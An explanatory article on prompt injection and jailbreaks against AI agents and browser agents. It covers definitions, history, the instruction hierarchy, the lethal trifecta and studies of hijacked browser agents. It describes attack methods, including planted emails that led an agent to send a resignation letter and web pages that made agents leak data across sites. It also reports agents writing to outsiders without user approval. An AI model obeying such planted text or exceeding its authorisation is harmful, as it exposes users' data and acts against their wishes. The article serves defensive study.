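# Prompt injection and jailbreaks in AI agents with tool and browser access

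## What are AI agents, prompt injections and jailbreaks?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads, chooses an action, acts through software, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task. People use agents to sort mail, book travel, write programs and operate websites. Much of what an agent reads comes from people its user has never met, and some users have bad intentions themselves. This exposes agents to two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those from its developer or user.

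Definitions of "agent" differ mostly in wording. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can perceive its environment, keep track of state over several turns, plan and carry out sequences of actions, and change its environment through tools or messages to other agents. Most of the danger comes from the last ability, which a plain chatbot lacks.

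### One errand, step by step

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarise the unread messages and draft a reply to the most urgent one. The assistant's model works from its context, the running text it receives each time it produces output. The model can only write text, so the software around it, called the harness, carries out whatever actions the model writes down. The harness also supplies the model's tools, instructions, permissions and logs.

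| Step | What happens | What enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness opens the session | Developer instructions: the assistant's job, its limits, a description of each tool | The developer, and whoever supplied the tools |
| 2 | The user types the request | User request | The user |
| 3 | The model calls the mail-search tool and the harness runs it | Tool result: three unread messages, from a colleague, a shop and an unknown sender | Those three senders |
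| 4 | The model picks the colleague's message and calls the drafting tool | Tool result: a confirmation from the mail program, with the draft | The mail program and the model |
| 5 | The model writes its summary for the user and the loop ends | The summary | The model |

Nothing goes wrong here, but from step 3 onward the context contains text written by people whom neither the developer nor the user chose. The harness may label this text as mail, but the model receives everything as one sequence, and nothing guarantees that it will treat a sender's sentence only as material to summarise, not as an instruction.

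A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending an email, running a command or opening a page. For example, the test assistant built for *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) could search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a URL, read and send email, look through the address book, and store notes for later sessions.

A browser agent views and operates web pages, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to a bank, a mailbox and a shop. It can then do more or less what the user could do there. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief Dane Stuckey recommended a logged-out mode for tasks that don't need the user's accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted and endorsed this advice in his blog series *Prompt injection*.

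A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and an outside service, such as a calendar or a shared drive. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol* compares it to USB-C, which uses one shape of plug for many devices. Without a common standard, developers would have to build a separate link for every pairing of agent and service. With MCP, someone writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers a set of tools and describes each one in plain language. The harness fetches those descriptions and shows them to the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the server and puts the answer into the context.

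The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread quickly. In July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated software builds presumably account for many of these downloads, so the figure is not a count of users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported fourfold growth within the year. This matters for security because whoever writes an MCP server also writes text that the model reads. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious tool descriptions and tool responses among the routes for prompt injection, alongside web pages, emails, documents and images.

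### Who writes, who loses control, who is harmed

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. We can usually distinguish the two forms from each other and from a jailbreak by asking who wrote the text, whose wishes it overrides and whom it harms.

| | Who writes the text | Whose wishes it overrides | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | The model developer's | People outside the conversation, or the developer's reputation |
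| Direct prompt injection | The user of an application | The application developer's | The application's owner |
| Indirect prompt injection | A stranger, in content the agent reads during its task | The user's | The user, or the user's employer |

A translation service provides a simple example of direct prompt injection. The developer writes a fixed instruction to translate, and the software adds whatever the user types. If the user types a different instruction and the model follows it, the user has taken over the developer's application. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are combined in this way. On his view, a jailbreak attacks the model's safety filters, while a prompt injection attacks an application built on the model.

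Some sources use "prompt injection" more broadly. Greshake and colleagues themselves applied it to attacks by users that get around content restrictions. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of security risks, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input. I would still keep the terms apart, for a practical reason that Willison gives. A filter trained to detect jailbreaks checks for requests about weapons or crime, so it may well let through an email that asks an assistant to look up some sales figures and forward them.

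If a user asks an agent for help with a fraud, gets a refusal, and keeps arguing until the agent complies, that is a jailbreak. The text that overrides the developer's rules comes from the user, not a third party, and the victims of the fraud are harmed. If the rule existed only in an application's instructions, such as a rule that a shop assistant must not offer refunds, talking the model out of it is also a direct prompt injection. Willison notes that many chat products keep some of their safety rules in such instructions.

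Suppose a user asks an agent with access to their mailbox to compare hotel prices. One of the pages contains instructions from its author, and the agent follows them and emails the user's travel documents to that author. This is an indirect prompt injection, and it harms a user who did nothing wrong. It involves no jailbreak, because the agent broke no safety rule by sending mail, which is part of its job.

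A prompt injection can also carry a jailbreak. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and could read the page open in the user's browser. When a user typed jailbreak text into the chat, Bing Chat ended the session, but when the assistant read such text on a page, the jailbreak worked. A filter still removed clearly forbidden answers while the model was writing them, but the model kept its unrestricted role in the questions that followed. The attack was an indirect injection because a stranger's text on a page overrode the user's wishes, and a jailbreak because that text also overrode the developer's rules. Microsoft's check on typed messages apparently did not cover text from a page, which may be why the attack worked. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a product of early 2023 and gave no success rate, so their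 evidence shows that the combination worked but not how often.

Willison observes that jailbreak techniques can also help prompt injections get past defences, especially those that rely on a second AI model to spot the attack.

Some incidents are borderline cases under these definitions. In June 2024 Willison described a demonstration chatbot that began answering questions as a gerbil. Its developer had loaded it with the documentation for Willison's own software, which included a sample prompt asking a model to play a gerbil. A search for passages related to the user's question had pulled that prompt into the context. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection, though there was no attacker. An attacker can also mislead an agent about its surroundings without giving it instructions. In August 2026 a reader objected that an attack on a coding agent was not a classic prompt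 injection because the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website, and Willison agreed.

### How the problem got its name

The security company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before it had a public name. Preamble had found that crafted input could disrupt classification tasks on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI then rented to software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the message within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and Preamble published the exchange that September. Ten days after the private report, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva publicly wondered whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post as the origin of the term.

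The name "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022. Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, prompted to translate some text, instead printed what the text told it to print, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which somebody types database commands into a form field and a careless program runs them as part of its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with their design at the time.

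People began exploiting the weakness before there was a fix. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and post a threat against the president.

In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* measured how often prompt injections worked against 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. It tested goal hijacking, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen sentence, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker tries to extract the application's hidden instructions. When the chosen sentence was a hateful remark about humans, hijacking succeeded in 58.6% of attempts on the most capable GPT-3 version. The best leaking prompt succeeded in 23.6%. Both attacks are direct injections and required no special skill.

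The hijacking attack worked in only 13.8% of attempts on the weakest of the five GPT-3 versions, but in 58.6% on the most capable. That could be because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's, though five versions of one model family are not enough to settle it. Success also depended on the sentence the attacker wanted the model to print. A harmless sentence got through 70% of the time and a violent one 49.3%. The model's reluctance to print violent text gave some accidental protection, but not against an attacker who wanted harmless-looking text.

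In all of these attacks, the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker only writes something the model will later read. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on their test assistant. In one run, the assistant read an incoming email, looked in the address book and forwarded the message to the contacts, so the email spread like a computer worm. In another, the assistant stored part of the attack in its notes and was compromised again in a later session when the user asked it to consult them. These were proofs of concept, because the assistant's tools returned prepared content and could not affect real systems. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and found that the attack was much less effective inside larger programs.

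### When a wrong answer became a wrong action

The harm from a prompt injection or jailbreak depends on what the application can do. In Willison's translation example, the user asks for French and gets something silly, which does little damage. In Willison's account, the usual result of jailbreaking a chatbot was an embarrassing screenshot. If the same model can read and send the user's email, the same weakness can expose private data.

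Li and colleagues explain that a filter can block a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but can't stop an email that an agent has already sent or a payment that has cleared. An agent also takes many actions in one task, and each action changes the files and accounts it reads next, so a bad early step can affect later ones. On misuse by users, they observe that a chatbot that refuses to write malware is safer than an agent that refuses to describe malware but will run a command that downloads it.

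Often no single step in an attack looks wrong. Chu describes attacks on agents that cause harm through a combination of authorised actions. In the mail errand, the user wants the assistant to be able to search the mailbox, open a message and write to a contact. According to Stuckey, attackers' goals range from biasing an agent's opinion while it shops to making it fetch and leak private email or passwords.

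The change was partly one of degree. A chatbot with web search could already read a hostile page, as Bing Chat did. An agent also doesn't need a dedicated sending tool to leak information. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a search or page request can itself carry information to an attacker, because fetching a web address sends a message to whoever runs the server.

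## Why do agents obey text written by strangers?

A model receives a stranger's email in the same form and through the same channel as its user's request. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight. This training works much of the time, but nothing in the design of current models guarantees that it always will.

### One sequence of tokens

A model reads its context as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It estimates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end, and repeats. It writes tool calls the same way. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, argues that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions at this level, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

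The arithmetic inside the model doesn't separate them either. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a model looks up every token in one table, which turns it into a list of numbers. The word "send" gets the same numbers whether the user typed it or a stranger did. The model then repeatedly updates each position in the text by adding up contributions from the positions it can see:

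update = Σ αⱼWhⱼ (over trusted positions) + Σ αⱼWhⱼ (over untrusted positions)

Here hⱼ is the current list of numbers at position j, W is a matrix the model learned in training, and αⱼ is the weight the model gives to position j. The model adds both sums into one total and uses such totals to choose its next action. To ignore the stranger's text completely, it would have to give that text no weight, and then it couldn't summarise the email.

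A shared channel matters more because developers train models to follow instructions, which is most of what makes them useful. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) observes that models will follow any instructions that reach them, whether from the operator or somebody else. Models also behave inconsistently, so a developer who adds a warning to the prompt can't be sure it will work on the next run.

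### Role markers and the instruction hierarchy

The harness puts special tokens around each message to mark its role, such as system, user or tool, and an outsider normally can't write the real tokens into an email. But these tokens go into the same sequence as all the other text, so they constrain a model only as far as it has been trained to follow them.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with the operating system's privileges. It proposed a ranking for OpenAI's models in which the developer's system message outranks the user and the user outranks tool results. A model shouldn't ignore all lower-ranked text, since a user who asks a car sales bot to speak Spanish is making a reasonable request. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such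 as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained this way resisted many more attacks, including jailbreaks, although the training data contained none. It also ignored or refused some harmless requests. For simplicity, Wallace and colleagues assumed that the model should ignore every instruction on a web page.

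OpenAI has since added a level. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the order is now system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for conflicts exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, then:

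Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any response in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose a developer forbids email to addresses outside the company, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page asks the agent to email the summary to an outside address. The agent can't follow all three instructions, so it discards the page's. If the page instead asks for an email to a colleague inside the company, that request conflicts with no higher-priority instruction, so the rule, read literally, would allow it. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem by counting unrelated instructions as conflicting. That works for a page the agent only has to summarise, but it's harder to apply when the user has asked the agent to deal with whatever it finds.

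Training on the rule helps. Guo and colleagues had one model write conflicting messages and revise them against the model in training, while a simple program graded the responses. When human testers adapted their attacks, the share of cases in which GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 63.8% before this training to 88.2% after it, though the attacks still succeeded in almost one case in eight.

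Security researchers distinguish a learned preference from an enforced boundary. An operating system that forbids a program to open a file will block the request however it is worded. A model trained to follow an instruction hierarchy is only likely to refuse, and an attacker can look for the exceptions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that attackers can automate this search.

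The labels are also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers fix a small set of roles during training, while agents receive instructions from many more sources. A message from the user's manager and one from an unknown sender may both arrive as tool results.

### How a model judges who is speaking

When a model obeys instructions on a web page, it may have recognised the page as a tool result and followed it anyway, or it may have lost track of who was speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation.

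Researchers placed the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of five role markers, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from a model's internal activity. Because the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When it was applied to real conversations, how the text sounded affected the results much more than its label did. Even after the researchers relabelled users' messages as tool results, the classifier gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20% of being a tool result.

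Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent that was summarising a web page and make it upload a private file. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and in 70% of those where it registered most strongly.

This helps explain why a model can do well on known attacks and then fail on a new one. If it has learned what typical attacks look like but doesn't reliably track who wrote what, an unfamiliar attack may get past it. Ye and colleagues think this describes current models in general, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence because they examined the internal activity of four moderately sized models, and larger ones might track roles better.

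### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and David C thinks the comparison now misleads people. He noticed that many security professionals with web application experience thought the two were the same kind of flaw, and so expected the same kind of fix.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command, whatever it contains. Similarly, hardware lets an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so an attacker who writes data to a writable region can't get the processor to run it.

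Both fixes work because databases and processors already handle instructions and data differently. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction. Detecting attacks, marking external text as data and training models to prefer instructions over data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He still recommends some of these measures because they make attacks harder.

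David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. A mail assistant fits this description because it can open the user's mailbox and an unknown sender can't, so the sender only has to mislead the assistant. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and says that developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

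David C likes a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, so an assistant reading mail from strangers would have no access to powerful tools. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C says, it may be a poor use for a language model. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into much of the web without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

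### When the stranger's text is part of the job

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not solve the whole problem, because the same sentence can be either, depending on the user's request. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose system message forbids it to share project details outside the organisation. The agent receives an email that is only material to read under one user request, but under another implies that the agent should share the details.

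*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) discusses an email whose sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent can't easily tell whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores every such claim will be safe from forged approvals, but it will also refuse refunds that the department head did approve.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a formal argument about two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a genuine approval and one with a forged approval that it can't check. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. Making either mistake rarer makes the other more common. The agent can avoid this trade-off only with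 better evidence, such as a cryptographic signature, the company's records, or confirmation from the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that whether such pairs exist depends on what a particular agent can verify. The argument therefore applies only to agents that must act on claims they can't check, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

Agents sometimes exceed what the user authorised even without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contained one request the user had authorised and another that involved writing to an outsider without approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user also stated that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Some apparent obedience to strangers may therefore come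 from agents interpreting the user's permission too loosely, which a clear instruction can often correct.

False data can do harm even if it contains no instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an attacker's data can end up in the details of a tool call even if the agent ignores every instruction in it. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that lists a fraudster's account number, the agent can follow only the user's instructions and still pay the fraudster, just as an accounts clerk could.

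### When obedience does harm

A hijacked agent can do only what its access allows. The best-known rule of thumb for spotting dangerous access is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could be used to steal data. Willison warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data.

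A single email tool can supply the whole trifecta, since it holds private messages, accepts text from anyone and can send email. The ability to send data out is the easiest part to overlook, because loading an image or showing the user a link to click can be enough. Willison counted more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw between 2023 and 2025. Their makers usually fixed it by blocking the way data got out, which left the model as easy to mislead as before. Users who connect tools from different sources through MCP may combine all three parts themselves, and no single vendor can then remove one.

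The trifecta describes data theft, but agents can do other damage too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists sending money and editing or deleting cloud files among the possible results of a successful attack. The table compares some simple cases.

| What the agent can do | What a hostile page or email could cause | Would stopping data leaks prevent it? |
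|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox and write to anyone | Private messages reach the attacker | Yes |
| Edit files on a shared drive | Files disappear or change | No |
| Pay with a saved card | The attacker receives money | No |
| Write to the user's colleagues | A false message goes out in the user's name | No |
| Compare products | The user gets biased advice | No |

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a broader test than Willison's. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as deleting a file or making a payment. This test flags many more agents, since nearly every useful agent reads outside text and can do something that would be harmful at the wrong moment. Willison's test is easier for an ordinary user to apply.

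### The resignation letter

OpenAI's December 2025 post also describes an attack that doesn't fit the trifecta well. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser and find weaknesses. In the published demonstration, the attacker model placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, treated it as authoritative, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

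The attacker didn't need access to the user's account, because the agent already had it. The agent acted as a confused deputy, using the user's authority to do what an outsider wanted. It had all three parts of the trifecta, but the harm didn't depend on stealing anything. A rule against sending private data to outsiders wouldn't have prevented this, since the letter contained no secret and went to the user's own chief executive.

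The demonstration also shows why the instruction hierarchy is hard to apply. The user had presumably never told the agent not to resign on their behalf, so to reject the email, the agent had to recognize that a resignation had nothing to do with an out-of-office reply. A person would see this easily, but the agent evidently can't be relied on to do so.

OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, but it doesn't mention such a request in its description of the demonstration. Unlike outsiders, the automated attacker could try an attack in a simulator, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack. OpenAI gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. The company used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent.

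### Is a complete fix possible?

In the same post, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". That June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher who contributes to the security organisation OWASP, considered it an unsolved architectural problem, because models process one token sequence and have no reliable way to enforce privileges within it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, went further and called prevention impossible in the general case, but said people are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that the research Schneier had cited concerned jailbreaks, and that other model designs might avoid the problem.

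The reader's second point is a good one, because the formal arguments for impossibility all depend on conditions. Pant and colleagues begin with the best possible test for whether a piece of the model's internal activity came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, its error rate is:

error = ½(1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of activity differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The error reaches zero only if they never overlap. Pant and colleagues show that the raw tokens overlap, since everyone uses the same words, but they only assume that the model's later activity, which also reflects labels and context, overlaps too. They then argue that training on a finite number of examples can't guarantee the right behaviour for every way of writing the same thing. This may well rule out perfection for current kinds of model.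 But the result doesn't establish how common failures must be, since a TV of 0.98 would give an error of only 1%.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) has a similar result for protective software that rewrites prompts before a model sees them. If the software leaves every safe prompt unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it can't make every output safe, because it can't do much to change unsafe prompts that closely resemble safe ones. A defender can avoid this limit by letting the software alter some safe prompts.

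Developers may still be able to make attacks rare. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios, but only with extra safeguards around the model. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person does.

Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on how often an attacker can try. Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and some targets will notice the failures, but sending another email costs almost nothing.

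Enforced separation avoids relying on the model's judgement. The theorem of Pant and colleagues doesn't apply if a program outside the model decides which actions to allow, or if separate systems process trusted and untrusted text. But separation makes the agent less useful. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that the standard version keeps all untrusted content away from the agent that holds the privileges. This guarantees security against prompt injection, but it also stops a coding agent from reading reports of the bugs it's supposed to fix. Less strict designs let selected information through.

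Much of the disagreement is therefore about what would count as a fix. Nobody has shown how to get a guarantee from a current model alone, and the arguments above give good reasons to doubt that anyone will. Developers can already guarantee that an agent won't take a particular action if they are willing to give up the tasks that need it. In March 2026 OpenAI itself recommended designing agents so that the damage stays limited even when some attacks succeed.

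## How have browser agents been hijacked?

Researchers have hijacked browser agents through web pages, social media comments, emails and calendar invitations. In their demonstrations, the agents gave away passwords, files and entire mailboxes. These attacks are possible because a browser agent can carry data and commands between websites that an ordinary browser keeps apart.

### What a browser normally guarantees

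Browsers follow the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, so a malicious site open in one tab can't read a bank's page open in another. The policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. It also covers cookies, the stored data that keeps a user logged in to a site. A page can embed another site in a frame, as news sites do with adverts, but normally neither can read the other.

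Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page w as:

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

The scheme is usually http or https, the host is the site's name, and the port is a numbered channel on the server. A script (a program that a web page runs in the browser) can read another page's data only if all three parts match. So two addresses that are identical except that one uses http and the other https have different origins, although most people would call them the same site.

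Browsers do not apply the same-origin policy uniformly. In 2017, Schwenk, Niemietz and Mainka ran 544 tests on ten browsers to study how it treats embedded pages, and noted that this part of the policy had no formal specification.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users, who can copy an account number from one site and paste it into another. A browser agent is software, but it works with the user's logins, keeps what it has read in its context, and can type it into the next page. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a bank transfer and then answer a comment on a forum. The transfer details are still in the agent's context when it opens the forum, where a stranger may have posted a comment asking for them. If the agent includes them in its reply, the same-origin policy doesn't block it, because no script has read the bank's page.

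### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages about a fictional Alice, with different animals on each page, and asked every agent which animals Alice liked. Horses, for example, appeared only on an embedded page, so an agent that mentioned horses had read that page. Other pages tested whether agents read hidden text or passwords, and whether they would type into a form. When an agent didn't show the behavior being tested, Roesner and Kohlbrenner repeated the attempt at least three times in fresh chats.

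They found very different designs. The table lists ChatGPT Atlas twice because its Agent Mode, in which the agent operates pages itself, behaved differently from its ordinary chat.

| Product | Reads an embedded page from another site? | Reads a tab from another site? | Types into a page when the user asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
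| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

An attacker can steal data across sites only if the agent can read from one site and act on another. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in these four products is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

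The other products were safer mainly because they could do less. Firefox gave the model only the text of the outer page, in a prompt that the user could see, so the model never received the embedded page. In several other products, Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't tell whether the agent was unable to take an action or had only been trained not to. Training is the weaker protection because an attacker may find a way around it.

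Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, had the most powerful abilities. It could run its own code inside any page, including pages embedded from other sites. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a working data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test sites. In one version, a malicious page took text from another site embedded in it. In the other, an embedded page took text from the page around it, as an advert might copy an email displayed beside it. The second version is more worrying because the first is limited by the fact that most sites with private data now block other sites from embedding them or don't show the user's data when embedded.

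Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study is strong evidence about what a successful prompt injection could reach, but not about how often one would succeed. They call their injection simplified and weren't trying to invent good ones. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. In a separate test, they asked each agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas obeyed, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused.

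One of the risks doesn't require an injection. Some agents keep a memory of past chats, and Comet could list animals from pages the researchers had visited much earlier. If a user lands on a fake bank page with a false phone number, the agent may recognise the page as a fake at the time. But when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may give the false one because it no longer connects the number with the fake page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't demonstrate this full scenario, though they did see Atlas confuse information from different tabs.

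Their paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are a little milder on a page of advice for the public, where they urge caution, especially with Claude for Chrome.

### How often does data cross between sites?

Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, a benchmark published in June 2026, to measure this. In each main test, the user first asks the agent to do an ordinary task on a page that contains private data, such as a bank account or a mailbox. The user then asks for another ordinary task on a page where an attacker has planted an instruction to reveal that data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted into the second page.

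Wang and colleagues paired ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), making 50 pairings. Nearly all the pages were synthetic, so no real person's data was at risk. They tested three open-source agents, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, 100 times per pairing with each of three models. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran only three tests per pairing for each model.

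The published results add up to 99 data-crossing violations in 150 runs for Atlas with GPT-5.5, and 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three runs are too few to tell much about any one pairing, but 150 are enough to show that the violations were not rare accidents.

The attacks' success depended heavily on where the data was to be sent. With hand-written attacks on BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, data from a staff portal reached Reddit in 3% of runs and Google Forms in 81%. For the other nine kinds of private page, the rate for Google Forms was 100%. Google Forms presumably worked better because the attacker controls a form completely and people normally enter personal details in forms, while an agent has less reason to put them in a Reddit comment.

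Low rates also depended on how hard the attacker tried. When a second model repeatedly revised the attack after seeing the agent's behaviour, the rate from the staff portal to Reddit rose from 3% to 49%. Wang and colleagues used this adaptive attacker only on the open-source agents, so the figures for Atlas and Comet come from the weaker, hand-written attacks.

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS without any attacker. A harmless page embedded another site's private page, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. Private data crossed between the sites every time, though the agent was doing roughly what the user had asked. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no planted text, the researchers saw no private data cross between the sites.

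### Four trust zones

Theft between websites is only one of the things that can go wrong. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, describes a broader threat model from a security company that had attacked several agentic browsers. It divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, where the agent keeps its conversation and working state
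- third-party servers, which usually run the model
- browsing origins, meaning each website the user visits, with its own private data
- the external network, including attackers' websites and documents

Every tool moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes, and demonstrated each of them.

| Class | What moves | One demonstrated outcome |
|---|---|---|
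| Injection | Untrusted content enters the chat | The agent recommended a company that doesn't exist |
| Context in | A website's private data enters the chat | The agent read a page from a site where the user was logged in |
| Reverse context in | The chat changes something on a website or in the browser | The agent logged the user in to an account owned by the attacker |
| Context out | Data from the chat leaves in a web request | The user's name reached the attacker |

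Willison's lethal trifecta consists of injection, context in, and context out. Reverse context in covers harms that the trifecta misses. A user who doesn't notice they are in the attacker's account may type private information into it. In another demonstration, an attack added pages to the user's browsing history, which could make it look as if the user had visited illegal sites.

Trail of Bits also took data from an Instagram account by sending it a direct message. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent read the attacker's message and leaked contact names or parts of other conversations. The attacker's message and the private ones had the same origin, Instagram. Limiting agents to one website at a time, which is roughly what Trail of Bits recommends, would still leave some room for attacks on sites that show users each other's writing.

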